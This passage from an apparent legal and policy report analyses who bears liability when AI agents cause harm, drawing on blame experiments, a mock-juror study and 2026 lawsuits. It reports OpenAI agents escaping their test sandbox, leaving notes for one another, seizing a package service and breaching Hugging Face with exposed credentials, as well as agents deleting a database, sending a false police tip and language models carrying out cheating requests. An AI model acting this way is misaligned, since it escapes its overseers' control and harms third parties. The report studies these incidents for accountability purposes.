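Researchers would also find the effect harder to measure. Birth certificates record complications, and aviation agencies keep registers of planes and crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable count of coding agents' tasks and unwanted deletions. If reported deletions fell after a new liability law, companies might have become more careful or merely more secretive. Companies also update agents frequently, so an agent may improve for reasons unrelated to the law.

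The small number of leading developers is another obstacle. Currie and MacLeod could compare doctors in different states, but a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a strict law in one large state could change the product for every customer and leave no comparison group. Deployers would be easier to study because there are thousands of them, and they decide locally which permissions an agent gets and who reads its logs. If one state made deployers liable for their agents' mistakes and its neighbours did not, researchers could compare the states, as long as all of them had begun collecting incident reports before the law changed.

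## Experiments on how people assign blame for machine harm

In American civil cases, juries often decide who was at fault and by how much, so liability rules depend partly on how ordinary people assign blame. Psychologists study this by giving people short stories about accidents and asking them to rate or divide the blame. The answers can help predict how juries and the public will react when a machine causes harm, but they cannot establish who deserves the blame, because most of the participants may be wrong.

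### The path model of blame

Many of these studies draw on a theory that Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out in *A Theory of Blame*. According to their "path model", someone who notices that an event has violated a norm first considers whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer considers whether they acted intentionally, and the answer leads to one of two paths:

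- **Intentional:** the observer considers the person's reasons, and assigns less blame if they justify the act.
- **Unintentional:** the observer considers whether the person should have prevented the event and whether they could have.

Nobody at Railway meant to delete PocketOS's database, so an observer would ask whether the company should have delayed the deletion and whether it could have. An observer judging the coding agent has to guess whether it meant to delete the database before knowing which questions to ask.

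Malle and colleagues also distinguish blaming a person from judging an act wrong. People can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but others expect anyone who blames a person to give grounds, such as what that person knew. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the model, attributes this expectation to the harm blame can do to the critic, the wrongdoer and the community. Blaming a program probably does the program no harm, so people may demand less evidence for that blame.

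*Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, questions whether people reason in this order. It argues that they may go back and forth between assigning blame and imagining how events could have gone differently. An observer who already wants to blame a company might then be more willing to believe that it could have prevented the harm.

### Seeing a guilty mind in a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute guilty states of mind to machines. Each of their 513 US participants read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell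 ill.

Participants' ratings of blame depended much more on what Jarvis knew about the pollution than on whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. They ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the other two. They could have chosen more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but they did not favour it more for the robot than for the employee or the company.

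Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in most versions. Oddly, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, but they did not test this explanation. The evidence for the effect is also weak, because the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not.

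Participants learned from the story what the robot knew, but nobody can establish what the PocketOS agent knew. The experiment shows that people will accept a description of a machine as knowing something and blame the machine more as a result. It doesn't show how they would decide what a machine knew if the two sides in a lawsuit gave different accounts.

### Human and automated drivers

Studies of car accidents disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars with two drivers, one in control and the other ready to intervene. When only one driver made the mistake that killed a pedestrian, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was human or machine.

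When a human driver and a machine driver both failed, participants blamed the machine less than the human. When the human was driving and the machine was supervising, the average blame rating out of 100 was 78 for the human and 53 for the machine. With the roles reversed, it was 73 for the human and 57 for the machine. When both drivers were machines, each received about 68, so sharing the mistake with a human seems to have reduced the blame on the machine.

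Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on carmakers to improve their designs, and suggest that safety regulation may be necessary. Their results fit Elish's observation that the nearest human takes the blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that this happens even when the driver could not reasonably have avoided the crash. Drivers who supervise automation tend to lose track of the road and need time to recover. Blaming them anyway is hard to reconcile with the path model, which predicts little blame for someone who could not have prevented an accident.

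Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that overall, people blamed an automated car more than a human driver who had made the same mistake. In the two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, each person judged either the car or the driver. People blamed both less in difficult situations. They had also rated the automated car as more likely to make a mistake, so the extra blame does not come from having expected it to drive better. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard.

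Shared control can explain why machines received less blame in the study by Awad and colleagues, but not why they received more in the 2021 studies, where the cars had only one driver. Awad and colleagues also tested cars with one driver, and when that driver failed to swerve, participants rated the human and the machine almost identically, at about 76. The extra blame in the 2021 studies was small, and the stories were different, so the wording may have mattered.

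Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, again found that people blame robots more for failing to act, yet the machine that shared a car with a human received little blame for failing to act. A lawyer could not safely predict from these studies whether a jury will be harsh or lenient toward machines in general, but could more safely predict that a machine's share of the blame will fall when a human also made a mistake.

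### Mock jurors and the AI system's share

Real jurors can't assign fault to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied who gets blamed instead. They recruited 199 US residents with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Before the main task, participants learned a simplified version of the legal test for negligence.

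Each participant judged two of four stories, for a total of 398 records. In every story, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

One story resembles the PocketOS case. An electronics seller manages a web server shared with a restaurant owner. The seller does not label the files or make backups, although the server provider has recommended both. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website and does not mention the seller's files. The system finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old orders, most of which belong to the seller. In the other stories, a scammer uses a fake recording of a woman's voice, a man with a kidney condition follows a harmful weight-loss plan, and an AI system reveals parts of an unpublished novel.

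The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system could not legally bear fault, and divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned how the law converts fault into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant could owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) put some fault on the AI system in at least one story. Participants put some fault on the system in about a quarter of all records. One participant thought the system that deleted the seller's data deserved the most blame because it had not checked with anyone. Another assigned that system 35 percent of the blame but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this.

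The fault participants assigned was only weakly related to whether they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel. The correlations were about 0.1 and might be zero. People may therefore blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind.

The second phase produced very different answers even from people who had agreed in the first. Three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked novel:

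| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, phase 2 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, phase 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, phase 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave all of the AI system's share of the fault to the deployer. Participant B increased the other shares in proportion, which raised the deployer's share from 40 percent to about 47 percent (40 / 0.85). Participant C moved fault to the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share.

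Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on the standard for what the deployer should have received. If the deployer should take all of the AI system's fault, blame leaked in 71 of 97 records (73 percent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). Participant B shows leakage by the first standard but not the second. Both percentages are shares of records, not of the blame itself.

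The choice between these standards is legal and moral. An employer takes on all of an employee's share of liability, which supports the first standard if an AI system is like an employee. When a defendant is bankrupt, American courts more often divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault, which supports the second. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their view of the humans involved, because proportional scaling leaves the humans' relative fault unchanged.

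Even the lower figure may partly reflect ordinary changes of mind, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list. The stories also made it easy to blame the victims, who had all contributed to their own losses, unlike the car rental firms in the PocketOS case. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that some victim-blaming may be an exception to standard models of blame, so research on accidents may not predict it well.

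For the humans in the stories, the path model predicted the ranking by fault better than the size of each share. When participants' own answers about duty and ability to prevent the harm ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons. But when participants gave the same answers for two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37 percent of the time.

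### When one percentage point decides the payment

Small changes in the share of fault assigned to a party can have large financial effects. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1 percent at fault receives nothing, while some states bar recovery only when the victim's share reaches around 50 percent. The share of fault that makes a defendant jointly and severally liable also varies, from any fault to a majority. Jurors who know these rules might adjust their findings to get the payment they want.

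In the third phase, about two-thirds of participants learned one of four rules with a threshold, and the rest learned rules without one. In the first group, 10 of 258 records crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the second. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but when Nguyen and colleagues combined the four, findings that favoured the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

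One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to restore compensation, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to 51 percent by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which was not in the story. Nobody who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. This looks like the backward reasoning that critics of the path model describe, although there are too few cases to show how common it is.

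Real jurors may adjust their findings more often. These participants could see their earlier answers, which may have discouraged changes, and did not know which defendants could afford to pay. They also worked alone and did not meet an injured victim. Nguyen and colleagues cite an observational study by Best and Donohue, which found that real juries were less likely to assign most of the fault to a victim in states where doing so would bar the victim from compensation.

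The proposed remedy is joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 30 percent to the deployer and 60 percent to a user with no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $90,000 from the deployer.

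This remedy would protect victims when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victims themselves. Under the first standard, blame moved to the victim and no one else in 23 of the 97 records in which participants had blamed the AI system. The remedy also does nothing if the jury assigns no fault to the deployer.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make an innocent deployer pay. The estimated effect of joint and several liability was indeed only 0.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval extends to 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible. The group also expects this liability rule to encourage companies to build safer systems. Currie and MacLeod's study of childbirth gives some reason to doubt this, since preventable complications fell when states restricted the rule. Joint and several liability is therefore easier to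 defend as a way to compensate victims than as a way to encourage care.

### The wish to punish machines

Danaher's retribution gap depends on people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents to look for this desire. Participants read about a harmful act by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. They rated responsibility, deserved punishment and awareness on a four-point scale, reported here as 0 to 3.

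| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

In a survey by Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish machines to some extent, although they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. Most did not expect the punishment to deter the machine or to serve as retribution, though they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay damages. The researchers repeated the survey with a more representative sample of 244 people and found the same pattern.

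People therefore seem to feel a retribution gap, at least when surveyed. Participants also thought that manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machine deserved punishment, so punishing a company might satisfy many of them. But ticking a box for punishment has no consequences for the participant, and the survey could not test Danaher's fear that people will lose faith in courts that fail to identify a culprit.

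Tigard could accept all these results and still say that the wish to punish a machine is a mistake. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that popular judgments do not settle whether machines can deserve blame. They reply that the mistake will still matter morally and legally if it becomes widespread, and that designers need to know how people will treat their machines.

### What blame can reveal

People's anger at a machine may also contain useful information. In an opinion article in the journal *PNAS*, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that AI systems cannot be responsible but that institutions should treat complaints about them as evidence of what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

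- **Ignorance:** people do not understand how the system works, which suggests that its makers have explained it badly.
- **Diminished control:** people could not overrule the system, which suggests that it has taken too much authority from humans.
- **Condemnation:** people think the system did something unacceptable, which calls for a review of the standards for its use as well as a technical repair.

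The mock-juror experiment gives some support to the idea that blame directed at a machine may partly reflect what its deployer did. Participants blamed the AI system in 37 to 40 percent of records for the two stories in which the deployer had contributed to the harm, but in only 10 to 16 percent for the other two. However, the stories also differed in other ways, and participants who had to reassign the AI system's blame often gave some of it to the victim or user. Investigators can use complaints to decide where to look, but they still have to check who could have prevented the harm.

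Killoran and Park propose their classification but do not test it. A real complaint may also fit all three categories, for example when a customer can neither understand nor stop an agent that is deleting records.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating tasks to machines can also change how people behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 US participants to report ten die rolls. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reports to a simple program.

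| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the program explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results among those who delegated. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which could have exaggerated the dishonesty of people who chose a middle setting without much thought. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead.

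The researchers suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they can profit from dishonesty without explicitly asking for it. This is plausible but not established, because the researchers also measured participants' moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The explanation may not be specific to machines either, since participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans.

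Language models carried out requests to cheat fully more often than people did. In the die-roll task and a second task about paying tax, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of these requests, although they would have earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit prohibition to the end of the user's request reduced cheating most.

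Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game about a shared danger. Unlike most studies of blame, the die-roll experiments used real money, but participants could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls, and nobody risked losing a job or being prosecuted. A manager with a large bonus at stake might be more tempted to cheat, or more afraid of the consequences.

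The interface also affects what investigators can prove about the people instructing the machine. If a manager at the freight company had told the purchasing agent to log in to a rival's system, the instruction would be strong evidence of purpose. A manager who only asks for lower costs leaves almost the same record whether they hoped for an intrusion or never imagined one. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

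## Incidents and lawsuits involving AI systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers without being told to. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what the agents did and what its staff noticed, so the case is a good test of whether better evidence makes it easier to hold someone responsible.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had asked its agents to complete ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had not asked them to do anything to Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the public internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure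 their full ability. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part.

The agents got out through a service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and found some of its users' login credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They obtained some of the company's own credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

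Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told the public on 21 July.

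There is much better evidence of what these agents were trying to do than in the PocketOS case. They left one another messages asking for material related to their evaluation tasks and passed on credentials that other agents then used. Breaking in was a means of finishing the tasks, and an agent intends its means under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended". Its staff appear not to have intended them, but the word is a poor description of the agents' own behavior, since they spent days looking for a way in.

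Techdirt objects to calling such agents rogue because, it argues, they were following instructions to reach a goal by any means necessary. This is partly right, since OpenAI did ask the agents to hack targets, but only those inside the test.

### What OpenAI knew

The agents had been misusing the package service for two months before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
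|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes in the package service, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Responders traced an alert to the security evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down, added protections and resumed the tests |
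| 8–13 July | Escaped through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realised |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

These facts resemble those in *Bank of New England*, where each employee knew part of the story. If a court pooled what OpenAI's teams knew, it could find that when the company restarted the tests on 7 July, it was aware its agents could get out. It could not find on these facts that the company knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems. Recklessness would be easier to argue than knowledge, but a prosecutor would need someone who was conscious of the risk and disregarded it, and the staff who had just repaired the service may have thought they had fixed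 the problem. Negligence would be the easiest to argue because, although the flaw the agents used in July was new to everyone, an escape to the internet had already happened in May.

### Why the hacking statute fits badly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" in an earlier version to "intentionally" to exclude people who get into a system by mistake or through carelessness. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the law assumes a human intended the break-in. As far as anyone knows, no human at OpenAI intended a break-in.

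The Act has one offence for damaging a computer recklessly and another for damaging it without any fault, but both apply only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. A further offence does not require access but requires intent to cause damage. A company that carelessly releases its agents therefore commits none of these offences, however great the damage. Victims can sue under the Act, but they have to prove the same violation, and the Act expressly bars civil claims for negligently designed software.

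This makes a prosecution unlikely. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts told the Associated Press any criminal case would face an extremely high burden. Prosecutors had filed no charges by 13 October, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* makes the position less clear because it treated a shopping agent's users as the ones who had accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the appeals court read "whoever" to mean a person. The ruling protected Perplexity, but it might not protect OpenAI, which built and ran the agents and set their tasks itself. Since no customer was directing the agents, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the "user".

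OpenAI could argue that Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, whereas OpenAI's own staff never sent anyone to Hugging Face. That seems a strong defense to a criminal charge, because the ruling settles only who accessed the site, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional. The court also warned against stretching an anti-hacking statute to cover new technologies, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

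Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, since its basic offence requires that the offender intend to get access and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of such harm should be an offence.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker the analogy of an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. The owner did not intend what the tiger did but knew that it could happen. The analogy shifts attention from the agents' intentions to OpenAI's precautions, which investigators can study. The law on tigers is stricter than Nelson's analogy, since it holds the keeper liable for the harm even if the cage was locked.

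### Suits over the breach

The 15 state attorneys general first tried to secure the evidence. Their letter of 3 August asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach, including notes left by agents, records of earlier intrusions and any internal complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could penalise the company if it let such material disappear. They also told OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could do so safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Such demands partly make up for the lack of any rule about what a developer must keep after an incident, but they arrive weeks later and cannot recover information that was never logged.

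The letter claims that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", which can be argued without establishing what the agents intended. It cites press reports that an agent had left instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. Because it covers causing access, this law is a better fit than the federal statute for a company that sets agents to work, but LASST must still prove knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused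 the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

On OpenAI's published account, actual knowledge of the break-in looks hard to prove. Wilful blindness is more plausible, because staff let an evaluation continue in June after tracing an alert to it. But that doctrine applies to people who avoid confirming what they suspect, and the responders did investigate. OpenAI can also cite *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal ruling that applied the same reading to the California statute, although it does not bind California's courts on state law.

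LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaint says OpenAI is both developer and deployer and is "thus responsible", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law rules out that defense, but proof that somebody at OpenAI knew is still missing.

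LASST may have a better claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones and does not generally require intent. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled its agents' guardrails and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The agents did not attack LASST, but it says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. LASST wants an injunction, so winning would change how OpenAI tests its models but would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

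California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to show such a loss. He sued on 16 November under the same law and for public nuisance, seeking restitution, an order against further violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company's own timeline partly supports the claim that it knew of the danger. Nuisance claims can require knowledge too. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead in old houses, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint knowing it was hazardous.

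Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organisations during security tests. But a problem shared across an industry does not necessarily excuse a company, because a whole industry can be careless, as the court held in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. Both California suits are at an early stage.

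### The Medicare portal and the false tip

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

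Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, so prosecutors there face much the same obstacle as those in the United States. The Criminal Code's corporate culture provisions would not easily remove that obstacle, because software, not an employee, carried out the act. The delay in telling the government is easier to judge, because investigators can establish when OpenAI's staff learned of the breach and whom they told, and a duty to report promptly would not depend on anyone's intent.

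Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a false tip to police. Intent is especially important under the rules on false reports. In California, reporting an offence to the police is a crime only if the person reporting it knows the report is false. A victim who sues over the report must overcome a legal privilege that protects the speaker unless they knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. These rules protect honest witnesses who turn out to be wrong. If a model sends a false tip, there may be no human who had the required knowledge, and the privilege may hinder the accused person's claim against the developer. A negligence claim about why the model was able to contact the police would be a better fit.

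### Companies and their chatbots' statements

Courts have had less trouble with cases in which chatbots gave customers wrong information. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

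In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim would probably have failed if Moffatt had needed to prove deceit, which requires a speaker who knows the statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but its reasoning is ordinary enough that courts are likely to agree.

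In June 2026, a German court ruled that the AI summaries in Google's search results are Google's own statements. A search engine that merely links to other people's falsehoods can often avoid liability until someone notifies it, but this protection doesn't cover statements the company makes itself. German law lets a court forbid an unlawful false statement without finding fault, although damages usually require at least negligence. The ruling is therefore most useful to people who want a falsehood removed, because neither the software's intent nor the company's matters for that.

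Fault decided *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) in a Georgia trial court. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued for defamation, and the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, for several reasons:

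- **Meaning:** given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the journalist's own doubts, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact.
- **Negligence:** Walters had not shown that OpenAI fell short of what a reasonable developer would do.
- **Actual malice:** Walters was a public figure, and no evidence showed that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
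- **Damages:** Walters had suffered no actual loss and could not recover the other kinds of damages he sought.

Walters would also have lost under the reasonable-care standard that Ayres and Balkin propose, because he failed to prove negligence and nobody had believed the statement. The case therefore does not prove that a requirement of intent shields AI companies. A private citizen who lost a job over an invented crime would have a much better claim, at least if an expert could describe a precaution that OpenAI had neglected. OpenAI's warnings that its product makes false statements helped its defense, but they raise a harder problem, because a company should not be able to excuse every falsehood with such a warning.

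### Deaths and deceptive marketing

The most serious claims concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots. *Garcia* was the first prominent case. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) counts seven suits filed in California in 2025 alleging that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios.

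In one of the best-known lawsuits over an AI system, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. None of these claims requires proof that ChatGPT or anyone at OpenAI intended to harm their son. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames misuse of the product, a standard defence in product liability cases.

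The parents later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, saying that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards against discussions of suicide before their son died. They can win compensation without proving intentional misconduct, but California allows punitive damages only if a plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice can include a conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, the evidence must implicate someone in its management. Even for punitive damages, the relevant state of mind is human, and the evidence of it would be in emails and decisions about safety rules.

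Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The central allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings claims for deceptive practices and public nuisance, and accuses Altman of reckless and wilful conduct. On 28 September the state also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing the technology further (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). By mid-November OpenAI faced suits in eight states over its products' effects on the public, according to Farrell (*Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, 2026).

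Florida's deceptive practices claim does not depend on the chatbot's state of mind, because it compares what OpenAI told customers with what the product did. Civil penalties under the state's law require a "willful" violation, but the standard is objective, since a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The claim is weaker on causation, because proving that an advertisement was misleading does not prove that a particular conversation led to a killing. Victims' families need proof of that link more than the state does.

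### How officials and companies describe responsibility

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that audit trails show agents following instructions. That description fits the Hugging Face breach no better than the PocketOS deletion, since the agents got past controls that OpenAI had set. His refusal to treat agents as independent actors makes more sense as a rule about who is responsible for what they do. The commission can stop an unfair or deceptive practice without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone, so it loses little by ignoring the agent's intentions. It is harder to say whether careless testing of an unreleased model counts as such a practice. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found lawmakers and lawyers divided over whether to use the commission's rules, the hacking statute or new laws.

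LASST's position is close to Ferguson's. It says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI describes the same conduct as "misaligned model activity". That may be accurate engineering, but it describes a property of the model, and a court will want to know about decisions, such as the one to resume testing on 7 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. This is generous and probably true, but a company can be negligent or even reckless without malice.

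Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies selling shares must disclose important risks and tend to list every one they can think of, so the warning does not mean Anthropic expects to lose such cases, but it does suggest that the company cannot safely assume it will win them. This uncertainty gives a developer some reason to take extra care, as the accident model predicts for firms that do not know how courts will judge them.

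### Cases that never reach judgment

The cases that end in a published judgment are unrepresentative. *Moffatt* was about a few hundred dollars, and Walters had lost nothing. Companies have strong reasons to settle the cases involving the greatest harm. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits. The trial judge had refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling that treated the app as a product. Settlements may compensate families sooner than a trial would, but they leave other developers without a finding about which safeguards were inadequate.

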